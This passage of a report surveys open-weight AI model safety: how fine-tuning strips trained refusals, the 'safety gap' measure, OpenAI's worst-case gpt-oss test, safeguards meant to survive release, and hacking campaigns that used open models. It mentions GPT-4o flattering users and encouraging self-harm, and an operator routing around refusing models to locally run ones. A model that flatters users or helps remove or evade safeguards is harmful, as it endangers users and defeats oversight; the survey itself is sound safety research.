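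In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have replaced downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120B, the open-weight model it released that August, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Even if OpenAI released corrected weights, modified versions would keep the flaw until their makers repeated the quantizing or fine-tuning on the new weights. Some users see this permanence as an advantage. For example, a hospital that has tested a model for a particular job may not want the developer to change it.

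Withdrawal works better for very large models than for small ones. By the time a developer deletes a 5 GB model from its page, thousands of people may already have it on their laptops. Few people can run Kimi K3 on their own hardware, so most of its users would lose access if the main hosts dropped it, at least until another host offered it. A developer has full control only before publication. In August 2026 Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

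Licence terms still apply to a downloaded copy, but a developer can't act on a breach it doesn't know about. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reviews earlier research and finds substantial doubts about whether acceptable use policies work or can be enforced. Developers ban different things and reveal little about how they enforce the bans. Some use licences that require ethical behaviour. An expert interviewed for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) warned that these licences have not been rigorously tested in court and can give developers a "false sense of security". The restrictions also tend to disappear when people upload derivatives. They probably have the most effect on established companies, which have lawyers and a reputation to protect.

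A model's trained refusals are part of its published weights, but people can remove them for a tiny fraction of what the model cost to train. Even harmless fine-tuning can erode them, as Tse and colleagues note, so a hobbyist who adapts a model to write Welsh or answer veterinary questions may unknowingly make it refuse less than the original. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards. Researchers who design safeguards to survive publication aim to make removal expensive rather than impossible.

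### Measuring what refusals hold back

The protection lost when a model's refusals are removed depends on what the model knows. In July 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues at the safety non-profit FAR.AI set out to measure this loss. They define a model's "effective dangerous capability" as its capacity to give accurate, usable instructions in answer to harmful requests. The safety gap is how much that capability rises when somebody removes the safeguards.

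Measuring this directly would take a set of realistic questions about weapons and attacks, with answers checked by experts. The researchers knew of no such test and thought that publishing one could be dangerous. They used an estimate instead:

effective dangerous capability ≈ accuracy × compliance.

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on a multiple-choice test of nearly 4,000 questions about biology, chemistry and hacking. The questions are harmless in themselves but cover knowledge useful for an attack. Compliance is the share of openly harmful requests that the model answers instead of refusing. The researchers had a list of 1,111 such requests (283 on biological weapons, 312 on chemical weapons and 516 on cyberattacks), and another AI model judged the replies.

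For example, a hypothetical model might answer 70% of the test questions correctly and comply with 10% of harmful requests. Its effective dangerous capability is 0.70 × 0.10, or 7%. If somebody removes its refusals, compliance rises to 95% while accuracy stays at 70%. Its effective dangerous capability is then 0.70 × 0.95, or 66.5%, so the safety gap is 59.5 percentage points.

Dombrowski and colleagues tested five Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and five Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion, with and without their safeguards. They give the most detail on the Llama biology tests, in which the original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of harmful requests. Removing the safeguards raised compliance to as much as 95%. Llama 3.3 70B complied far more often than the others even with its safeguards in place.

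Removing the safeguards made no significant difference to accuracy, which suggests that Meta's safety training had stopped the models from giving out dangerous information but had not erased it. Accuracy rose with size, from about 55% for the smallest Llama to about 85% for the largest. If both complied with 95% of requests, their effective dangerous capability (accuracy multiplied by compliance rate) would be 52% and 81%. With safeguards intact, most of the Llama models scored below 5% on this measure, whatever their size.

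The safety gap therefore widened as the models grew, and Qwen showed the same pattern. A developer who tested only the released versions would have concluded that the small and large models were about equally safe. According to Dombrowski and colleagues, leading developers usually tested this way at the time. Alibaba apparently ran its published safety tests of Qwen 2.5 with the model's refusals in place, and DeepSeek had reported no safety tests.

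Removing safeguards sometimes, but not always, made a model worse in other ways. The quality of answers to harmless trivia questions fell by 10 to 30 percentage points in some versions, with smaller drops in larger models, and hardly changed in others.

### How far to trust the measure

The estimate is too high for the least capable models. Each question on the accuracy test has four possible answers, so a model with no relevant knowledge would get about 25% right by guessing. If removing its safeguards raised its compliance from 5% to 95%, it would have a safety gap of 22.5 points despite having no dangerous knowledge. Correcting for guesses lowers the smallest Llama's accuracy from 55% to 40% and the largest's from 85% to 80%. This strengthens the main finding, because the largest model's accuracy is then twice the smallest's instead of about one and a half times.

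Multiplying the two numbers also assumes that a model is as good at harmful questions as at the harmless ones on the test. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is too high if models do worse on the harmful ones. Models seem likely to do worse on anything that requires a long, correct plan, since picking the right answer from four is much easier than writing instructions that work.

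The models are also old. Llama 3.1 405B dates from July 2024 and Qwen 2.5 from that autumn, and open-weight models have improved greatly since. Repeating the test on a current model would be of limited use. The largest Llama already answered about 85% of the questions correctly, so a newer model could score at most about 15 points higher, however much more dangerous it was. The multiple-choice test also wouldn't measure how well models carry out long tasks by themselves, which is the biggest change since 2024. A model that can break into a network may score no higher than one that can only describe how networks work.

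Both families had fairly basic safeguards, and two families are too few to establish a general rule. The finding that refusals hold back more knowledge in larger models is still plausible for other models trained in the same way, because knowledge tends to grow with size and ordinary refusal training doesn't remove it.

### Newer models that seldom refuse

More recent tests of open-weight models have mostly left their safeguards in place. These tests show that some models refuse so little to begin with that there is not much to remove.

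SaferAI, a safety non-profit, tested GLM-5.2 in the summer of 2026 on offensive hacking tasks and on biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. The Next Web, citing TechCrunch, reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

CAISI got a more mixed result from the same model. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 hacking requests that clearly stated a malicious purpose, even when CAISI used publicly available "jailbreaks", prompts written to trick a model into complying. But it never refused when CAISI set it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on real software flaws, with no malicious purpose stated. GLM-5.2 thus seems to respond more to how a request is worded than to what the work could be used for. SaferAI's finding of no refusals applies only to the tasks that SaferAI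 chose.

In biology, GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive questions than other Chinese models but many more than the American models CAISI tested, and in greater detail. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. It ran GLM-5.2 without any added filter, as a person at home would, and ran the American models with all the protections customers normally face. The comparison therefore shows what the public could get from each model, and part of the difference comes from hosted safeguards rather than from training.

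UK AISI and CAISI found in July 2026 that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to build attacks or break into a simulated company network. AISI also said that safeguards did little to impede its own tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

These models have a safety gap close to zero for hacking tasks of this kind. Removing K3's refusals would gain a person almost nothing, because K3 already carries out these tasks.

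A developer can reasonably choose to make its model refuse less. Someone testing the security of their own company's network needs a model that will attack it, and a model often cannot distinguish that person from a criminal. The refusals that stopped SaferAI from completing its test of Opus 4.7 would presumably stop many honest security workers too. A company that hosts a closed model can check who its customers are and relax the limits for those it trusts, but the publisher of an open-weight model has to choose one setting for everyone.

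### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Anyone can alter a published model, so it is useful to know before release how dangerous a determined person could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to find this out for gpt-oss-120B. Their results contributed to the company's decision to publish the weights.

The researchers acted as a skilled attacker who could spend at least a million dollars on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They made a version of gpt-oss that refused almost no unsafe requests and could still do as well as the original on general tests. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

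They compared the altered versions with o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest closed models, and with three open-weight models from China: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" risk level in both fields. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known biological threats than they could get elsewhere.

In OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered gpt-oss scored lower than o3 on all but one, where it was one point ahead. It answered written questions well but was worse than human experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures, even after training for that skill. On tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3, and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model when both could search the web.

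The hacking results were weaker. All versions of gpt-oss scored below o3, and the extra training helped little. No model, including o3, could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. On professional-level contest puzzles, the researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker working on a private copy of a program could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden on a live network probably could not. The original gpt-oss had refused none of these hacking tests, so American open-weight models can also have a safety gap of about zero in this area.

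Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available from open-weight models but would not significantly advance them. They were judging marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what people could already do with existing models and other sources. On most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored about as well as unaltered gpt-oss.

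OpenAI wanted to release gpt-oss, so it had an interest in comparisons that made the model look safe. But its researchers gave gpt-oss extra training for harmful uses and left the Chinese models as they were, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than if all the models had received that training. For biology, the researchers also compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 without refusals, as a stand-in for what an attacker might get by tricking the public version. Ordinary customers had no access to the version without refusals. Scoring below it shows that gpt-oss was under OpenAI's danger threshold, but not that the public could already get the same help from o3.

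The researchers may also have underestimated the worst case. They list small training sets and simple supporting software among the study's limits, and outside developers can improve on both for years after a release.

The conclusion also dates from August 2025. By then, OpenAI had already begun treating a newer closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High risk in biology. Open-weight models have since overtaken that summer's closed models on general tests, so the comparison with o3 would probably be less reassuring in a similar study today. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models could reach the High level if progress continued, and that safe releases would then require new methods.

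*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats this kind of testing as a requirement for open-weight models. When developers skip it, governments have not done it in their place. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 only with its trained refusals in place and described its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

### From a safety gap to actual harm

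A large safety gap means a model would give many more correct answers to dangerous questions if somebody removed its refusals. Several other things have to be true before those answers hurt anyone.

The harm a model's answers can do depends on whether someone can act on them. A person making a biological weapon needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, and the laboratory procedures that gpt-oss struggled with are close to this practical work. Companies that make DNA to order can also check what customers request, and changing a model's weights does not affect those checks. Hacking has fewer such obstacles, because the model can carry out much of the attack itself and the attacker needs little more than a computer. The same safety gap would therefore be more worrying in hacking than in biology, although a successful biological attack could do far more damage.

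Altering a model also gives little new help if an equally capable model without refusals is already available. This argument is sound for any single release but can mislead over a series. Suppose each new open-weight model scores two points higher than the last on a test of dangerous ability. Every developer can truthfully say that its release changed almost nothing, yet after twenty releases the score has risen by 40 points. Both Wallace and colleagues and Tse and colleagues warn about this and want developers to consider the total risk as well as the latest increase.

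Safeguards on closed models can also be bypassed. FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web. When a person can trick a closed model into answering, an altered open-weight model gives them less of an advantage than its safety gap suggests. But xAI and Google can block a jailbreak once they know about it and may notice the person using it, while an altered open-weight model keeps answering, unobserved, for as long as its owner has it.

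People also need hardware that can run the altered model. In the Llama and Qwen tests, the widest gaps belonged to the largest models, which are the hardest to run at home. Llama 3.1 405B needs about 203 GB even at 4 bits per parameter. Tse and colleagues therefore expect the misuse of frontier open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced groups. Rented servers make large models easier to run, and people can download models that others have already altered.

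Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. The number shows that unrestricted models are easy to find, but it is poor evidence of how much harm they do, because many of the people who download them may have harmless uses in mind, such as writing a convincing villain for a crime novel. Recorded cases of misuse are better evidence of harm, though developers have no logs of how private copies are used, and some misuse will never come to light.

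## Safeguards designed to survive publication

Refusal training leaves a model's dangerous knowledge in place, which is why people can remove the refusals so easily. Researchers who want a safeguard to outlast publication therefore work on the knowledge itself. Some keep dangerous material out of the training data, while others try to erase the knowledge afterwards or make it slow to relearn. Filtering the training data has the strongest support, but the evidence comes from models far smaller than the leading ones and from subjects that depend on specialised facts.

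### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A language model learns most of its facts in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. If the pretraining text contains nothing about a subject, anyone who wants the model to know it has to find suitable documents and train the model on them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on biology that could help someone make a weapon. Most of the researchers worked at AISI or EleutherAI, a non-profit research group.

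Their filter had two stages. A simple program first searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which another AI model had compiled from 24,453 documents on risky biology. About 92% of documents passed this check and went straight into the training text. A small classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, then checked the rest and discarded those it flagged as dangerous. It used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model itself.

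The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and discarded every document the blocklist flagged. Even so, the filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, reading comprehension and common sense. The filtered models did no better than chance on a version of the biology test that prevented them from comparing the possible answers. That version is more trustworthy than the original multiple-choice test, where a model can score 46% by always choosing the longest answer.

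The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The effect of filtering lasted through 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles did not restore the knowledge, so a hobbyist who fine-tunes such a model for an unrelated task, such as writing Welsh, is unlikely to undo the safeguard by accident.

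The filtered models could still use material supplied in the prompt. They did well when O'Brien and colleagues asked them 1,000 biology questions, each accompanied by a scientific abstract containing the answer. Anyone running a model at home can connect it to a search engine, which supplies text in the same way. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right document can also read it, so the model adds less. This argument is good for single facts but weaker for a long plan that draws on many papers.

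The researchers had more success when they combined filtering with "circuit breaking", further training that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. Models with both defences resisted answering even when given the abstract. But every defence failed when the researchers both trained a model further and gave it the documents.

Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic and harmful text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the difference arises because a model learns a precise scientific fact from a few documents, but needs no special knowledge to be rude or to go along with a harmful request. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds filtering more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.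 Results vary even for scientific knowledge. Casper and colleagues note that filtering has failed for some niche topics, and that OpenAI's researchers found it ineffective in gpt-oss.

The main drawback of filtering training text is that it removes good text along with the bad. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, because unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents. Filtering across many languages is harder still. Developers already filter training text for other reasons. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and personal data from a new model's pretraining text, and leaves filters for specific harms to future work.

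### How researchers score durability

To find out how long a safeguard lasts, researchers try to undo it and record how much further training that takes, in steps, tokens or computing:

durability = the least further training, among all attempts made, that brings the unwanted ability up to a chosen level.

Suppose three attempts to defeat a safeguard succeed after 8 million, 5 million and 2 million tokens. The safeguard's durability is the lowest of these, 2 million tokens. If a fourth attempt with better settings succeeds after half a million, that becomes the durability. Further attempts can only lower it, so every published figure is an upper limit on what the safeguard would withstand from a more skilful opponent. If all the attempts fail, the researchers have learned only that efforts of that size and kind were not enough.

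It matters who tests a safeguard. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers who develop a safeguard often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. When other researchers have tested safeguards added after pretraining, the best have lasted several hundred steps.

Running many steps can also be cheap. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attempts took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors, or roughly $100 at $3 per processor-hour. They accept that someone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more, but argue that good training text would be harder to get. The collection they used, a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material, cost more than $200,000 to make, including its test questions. But only one group would have to pay that much before sharing the result.

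The score should also account for damage to the model. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, found that a model could appear very dangerous on a test of harmful answers after losing most of its general knowledge. One model's score on MMLU-Pro fell from 59% to 18%. Such a model would answer requests for help with an attack, but its answers would not be much use. *TamperBench* therefore counts a tampering attempt as successful only if the model keeps at least 90% of its original MMLU-Pro score.

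### Training a model to resist changes

Tamper-resistant training uses simulated attacks to make a model harder to modify for harmful use. In TAR, which Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in 2024, the training program repeatedly fine-tunes the model for harmful use, as an attacker would, then adjusts the original weights so that the same fine-tuning would achieve less. It also aims to preserve the model's ordinary abilities. If the method works, further training makes slow progress towards the harmful ability.

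The rehearsal can cover only some of the changes people might make. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models, including five with published defences, against nine kinds of modification. For each model and modification, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that stayed within their limit on damage. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 (a refusal or useless reply) to 1 (a full and convincing answer), and all 21 models reached at least 0.74.

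TAR lowered the worst score for one Llama model from 0.88 to 0.76, but the defended model performed much worse on MMLU-Pro. Even before tampering, it scored about 18%, compared with 45% for the ordinary version. Failure to follow the required answer format accounted for 8 points of the drop, and wrong answers accounted for the rest. Two other defences cut the Llama models' scores to between 7% and 9%, about the same as guessing, and still failed to prevent harmful answers after tampering.

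Defences did better against weaker attempts. Hossain and colleagues also ran attempts of at most 64 steps, in which only 2% of the training examples were harmful. Under those conditions, a carefully tuned defence called Booster cut the harmfulness score of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. Against full-strength attempts, the score still reached at least 0.82 with every version of Booster and TAR they tried. Such defences might help a hobbyist whose dataset contains a few harmful examples, but they would not stop someone who meant to remove the safeguards.

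Most of the tested models had 8 billion parameters or fewer. In brief trials without added defences, two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, were about as easy to alter.

### Unlearning, with and without distillation

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge of a subject from a model that has already been trained on it. The developer trains the model further on two collections of text, one to make it worse at the unwanted subject and the other to preserve its performance on everything else. RMU, a widely tested method from 2024, pushes the model's internal numbers in a random direction whenever the model processes unwanted text, which makes them useless to later layers. Unlearning costs much less than filtering because the developer does not have to retrain the model from scratch.

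Unlearning also tends to hide knowledge without removing it. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples undid the effects of leading methods.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model can seem to have forgotten something completely and still relearn it quickly. The researchers trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs almost exactly matched those of the English-only model in both languages. It now behaved as if it had forgotten Korean. But when the researchers trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster, so its weights must have kept traces of the language.

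A model trained from random weights to copy the same outputs did not have this weakness and picked up Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The researchers therefore proposed unlearning a subject and then distilling the result into a new model, which copies the unlearned model's behaviour without reusing its weights.

Training a new model from nothing is expensive, so they also tried a cheaper version, called UNDO, that damages the unlearned model and then repairs it:

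damaged weights = (1 − a) × unlearned weights + a × b × random numbers.

The number b sets the size of the random numbers, and a sets how much of the old model to discard. With a at 0.2, each new weight keeps 80% of its old value. The damaged model then learns to copy the unlearned one on ordinary text until it has recovered at least 95% of its useful ability. Raising a makes the unwanted subject harder to relearn but lengthens the repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered text and used 60% to 80% of the computing. The researchers also had to label only 0.01% of the training text, whereas filtering requires checking all of it.

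Those results come from small models and artificial tasks. In a more realistic test using biology and hacking questions on a 2-billion-parameter Google model, UNDO still slowed relearning. But the model's general knowledge score fell by nearly 5%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think the repair stage was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training. The method may suit the small models that hobbyists run, because developers already make many of these by distillation and could first remove dangerous knowledge from the teacher model.

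### Building resistance into pretraining

Unlearning starts after a model has learned the unwanted subject, but *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) suppresses the subject during the model's initial training. Glarou and Jaggi used medicine as a harmless stand-in and first filtered out the most medical fifth of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, adjusting the weights to make the correct next token less likely.

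They then trained each finished model on medical papers until it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows how much text that took, in millions of tokens.

| Method | 113 million parameters | 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning (RMU) | 0.17 | 0.15 |
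| Filtering documents, with suppression | 0.39 | 2.09 |

The larger model took about twenty times as long to catch up after suppression as after document filtering, and this advantage grew with each increase in model size. Suppression only slightly worsened general text prediction. The model with suppression did somewhat worse than the filtered one on general questions, and the gap was larger in biology, the subject closest to medicine.

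The barrier is still low in absolute terms, since one H100 would take about half a minute to process 2.09 million tokens, by the usual formula for training. The advantage also narrowed as attempts went on. By the end of Glarou and Jaggi's longest attempts, the suppressed model did no worse on medical questions than the one trained with token filtering.

Filtering alone failed here after 100,000 tokens, while O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood 300 million. Much of the difference probably comes from what each group measured. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their style and vocabulary, but it needs particular facts to answer O'Brien and colleagues' questions. Medicine is also a far broader subject, and much of it must have remained in the filtered text. Durability figures from different studies are therefore comparable only if the tests are the same.

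O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach models false biology by adding error-filled rewrites of biology documents to their training text. This did not improve on filtering and often raised the models' biology scores, perhaps because even false biology made them more familiar with the field.

AE Studio's *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAM, a method that lets a model learn dangerous subjects but keeps each one in a separate small module. What the model learns from virology texts, for example, is steered into one module, which the developer can later switch off. The developer could keep the full model on its own servers for approved scientists and publish a copy without that module. The paper reports that, at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, one GRAM model behaved much like several models trained separately on filtered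 data. Anthropic, whose researchers collaborated on the work, says it has not tried GRAM at frontier scale or in any Claude model. The tests also measured how well models predict text, not how well they carry out real tasks.

### Tracing derivatives

Even if people can alter a model, it would still help to know where the altered versions came from. Developers can hide a watermark in the weights, either as a faint pattern in the numbers or as an unusual response to a secret prompt. Researchers can also infer a model's ancestry by comparing its weights with those of known models, since fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly. Casper and colleagues report that researchers have reconstructed family trees of models from their weights alone.

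Hobbyists routinely quantize, fine-tune and merge models, and any of these changes can make current watermarks undetectable, according to Casper and colleagues. Methods for inferring a model's ancestry mostly assume a single parent, so they don't handle merged models well. They also struggle with distillation, because a student model need not share any weights with its teacher. Mapping all of Hugging Face with current methods would take millions of comparisons. Tse and colleagues still think tracing is worthwhile, because it makes anonymous misuse harder and can help establish responsibility afterwards.

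Tracing works on files that somebody publishes or hands over. A model hub could use it to find unlabelled copies of a model that its developer has withdrawn, but it cannot inspect a copy that stays on a home computer. Watermarks in the text that such a copy writes can still be detected if the text is posted online. But many depend on the software that picks each token, which the computer's owner can replace.

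A related idea, "proof of training", could help people who download models. It would let a developer show mathematically that it had left certain documents out of its training data, without revealing the rest. Casper and colleagues say such proofs require too much computing to be practical for models with billions of parameters and trillions of training tokens.

### Protection in hardware

Several proposals would make a model's files useless without permission. With hardware locking, the weights run only on processors that can prove they are approved. A developer could also encrypt the weights and have the graphics processor decrypt them with a key the owner never sees. Tse and colleagues call encryption and key management promising in concept but say nobody has demonstrated them at frontier scale.

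Locking seems unlikely to work on most home computers. Casper and colleagues say it requires highly specialised, secure hardware, whereas hobbyists run models on Macs, second-hand server parts and graphics cards from 2020. If a developer refused to support such machines, most of the people who now run its models at home would lose access. The lock would also have to hold on every machine, since a single leaked copy of the decrypted weights would run on machines without it.

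Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, would in principle work on ordinary hardware. In one proposal, the developer publishes encrypted weights and must encrypt each user's prompt before the model can process it. Current systems can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, which are smaller than even the small models that most people download.

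A third possibility is to publish most of a model and keep a few layers on the developer's server. A home computer could run the published layers, but it would need to contact the server for every token, which adds delay. People can also reconstruct a small missing part fairly easily, and researchers do not yet know how much harder this becomes as models grow or the hidden share increases.

None of these arrangements is an open-weight release in the usual sense, because the user cannot run the whole model independently. Casper and colleagues see them as possible steps toward full release, and expect hardware locking and homomorphic encryption to help only in niche cases.

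### What developers say they have done

Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025. For six of them, the developers mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, in passages ranging from a sentence or two to a full section for IBM's Granite. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing what happens when somebody alters the weights. No developer mentioned tamper-resistant training or methods for tracing derivative models. Developers may use methods they don't write about, but Casper and colleagues note that companies have little incentive to develop safeguards that someone can always undo with enough effort.

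Moonshot says it removed cybersecurity data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the clearest example of a safeguard designed to survive publication among the leading releases of 2026. As far as public documentation shows, none of the year's leading open-weight models underwent unlearning or tamper-resistant training. The framework that Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI recommends filtering training data, but its account of GLM-5.3 covers only how the company staged the release.

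Thinking Machines, an American company, released the 975-billion-parameter model Inkling in July 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* says that refusals cannot count as a lasting safeguard and describes filtering as a research question rather than an established solution. The company fine-tuned versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests and found them no more capable than existing open-weight models. It therefore based its decision to release the model on marginal risk, not on any protection in the weights. In *Inkling*, Willison (2026) found almost nothing of interest in the model's training-data documentation.

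### Could these methods make release acceptable?

Supporters of these methods point out that nobody can reactivate an ability a model never had. Tse and colleagues consider filtering one of the most durable defences. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has named modular training among methods that may make open-weight models safer, according to AE Studio, which led that research. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, acknowledge that critics have found these methods either easy to get around or damaging to useful abilities, but think it far too early to dismiss them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls built-in safeguards promising but early-stage and technically demanding.

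Thinking Machines gives the best reason to expect filtering to last. Much of the dangerous knowledge in biology consists of experimental results, such as which conditions or reagents work. A model learns these from particular documents and cannot easily deduce them, however well it reasons, because finding them takes experiments.

The opposing view is that a capable enough model will work out what a filter removed from its training text. Thinking Machines concedes that general reasoning might make this possible. Casper and colleagues point to studies in which models pieced together knowledge from scattered hints in their training text, and ask whether dangerous abilities could emerge from documents that a filter had approved. Anthropic raises the related possibility that some abilities are so closely tied to general knowledge that no method, including filtering and GRAM, can separate the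 two.

Hacking looks like such an ability, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same understanding as writing or repairing one. Even without the data that Moonshot removed, Kimi K3.1 Pro reportedly scored not far below Claude Fable 5.1 on ExploitBench. Moonshot has not shown how the model would have scored with that data, so the filter may have had some effect, but it did not keep the model from becoming good at building attacks. A developer could therefore make a better case for filtering against biological misuse than against hacking.

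Even in biology, the experiments are weak evidence about the models that worry people most. O'Brien and colleagues' models had 6.9 billion parameters and were not trained to hold conversations or use tools. A frontier model may need fewer examples to learn a subject, and it can search for missing facts and combine what it finds. But human novices search a field less well than experts do, and a filtered model might have the same weakness. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models. A useful test would give the same search tools to a filtered model and an unfiltered model of the same size, and compare how far each gets on a long, realistic task.

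## What harm and benefit have been recorded

A determined person can usually remove an open-weight model's safeguards. How much harm this causes depends on what people do with the model and what they could have done without it. By December 2026, investigators had found that open-weight models were used in several hacking campaigns, and researchers had linked them to sexual images made without consent. No publicly known biological attack had been carried out with the help of one. Some benefits, such as lower cost, are easy to document, while others depend on what closed services might have offered instead.

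### The marginal risk argument

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out how to judge whether publishing weights makes a particular danger worse. They look for marginal risk, comparing open models with closed ones and with older technology such as web search. Their analysis has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources. A lone hacker works differently from an intelligence agency.
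2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them, such as spam filters or laws against distributing certain images.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against whatever is added, perhaps with the same models.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

Suppose criminals commit 1,000 successful frauds a year without an open model and 1,300 with it, and a better filter would stop 200 of the extra 300. The marginal risk is then 100 frauds a year, even though a newspaper could accurately report that criminals had used the model in hundreds of frauds.

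An open release can look dangerous compared with a world without the model, but much less so compared with a closed version whose safeguards often fail. Kapoor and colleagues applied their framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and judged six of the analyses too incomplete to show that open models had added to the risk, though they did not call those studies wrong. They acknowledge that the framework covers only known threats and offers no way to weigh risks against benefits.

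### Hacking

In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk of open models as low for one kind of hacking, the automated search for software flaws. Attackers already had free tools for this, and defenders could run similar tools first, protect their systems in layers and pay outsiders to report flaws. The researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had used open models this way. Their conclusion assumed that defenders would keep their better access to tools and invest in using them.

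Plenty of evidence now shows that people use open-weight models, though less of it concerns private copies than headlines suggest. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported malware called LAMEHUG and linked it to Fancy Bear, a Russian military hacking group. LAMEHUG sent its requests to Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 through Hugging Face, according to VPN Central's *Threat Actors Use AI Tools for 30-Minute Domain Compromise in 2025*. The model therefore ran on a company's servers, where someone could have cut off access.

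In July 2026, Palo Alto Networks Unit 42, a security company's research team, described a campaign in which a hacker in Zhuhai, China, had a DeepSeek model choose targets and attack them without supervision. The hacker used the model through DeepSeek's own service. All the attacks that the model ran by itself failed, and the confirmed damage, including data stolen from three organisations, came from the hacker's manual work. Unit 42 thinks the model failed only narrowly, because its attacks would have succeeded against targets with weaker settings. The hacker also tried Western models. OpenAI confirmed that its safeguards had refused requests, and it disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign. The case reflects badly on the safeguards in DeepSeek's hosted service, but the hacker would have had the same help if DeepSeek had never published the model's weights.

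The Taiwanese firm TeamT5 found in August 2026 that state-linked groups in China had more than doubled their attacks after they began giving routine work to AI. The Straits Times' *China’s hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say* reports that the groups favour DeepSeek because it is cheap, capable, easy to customise and seldom refuses. TeamT5 could not always tell which model a group had used. The firm had recorded no incident involving Kimi K3, which it believes costs too much for hackers to run.

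In October the American security company CrowdStrike reported that Chinese state-linked hackers had attacked more than 200 organisations in 11 days and seriously compromised at least nine, including two US pharmaceutical companies and two Latin American foreign ministries. The hackers relied heavily on DeepSeek and an AI security-testing tool, and also used an unnamed subscription model, according to the news report quoted in HotAir's *Chinese Hackers Are Using Chinese AI Tools Now* (2026). It is unclear from this account whether they ran DeepSeek themselves.

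Acronis' *BOSSAI*, published in November 2026, describes the clearest recorded crime involving private copies. A single operator in Taiwan set up twelve AI agents to target hundreds of organisations in eleven countries, including banks, universities and emergency services. Commercial models helped to build the system but refused to look for or exploit security flaws. Chinese open models offered as commercial services also refused, and lectured the operator about the law. The operator then switched to locally run models, which did not refuse.

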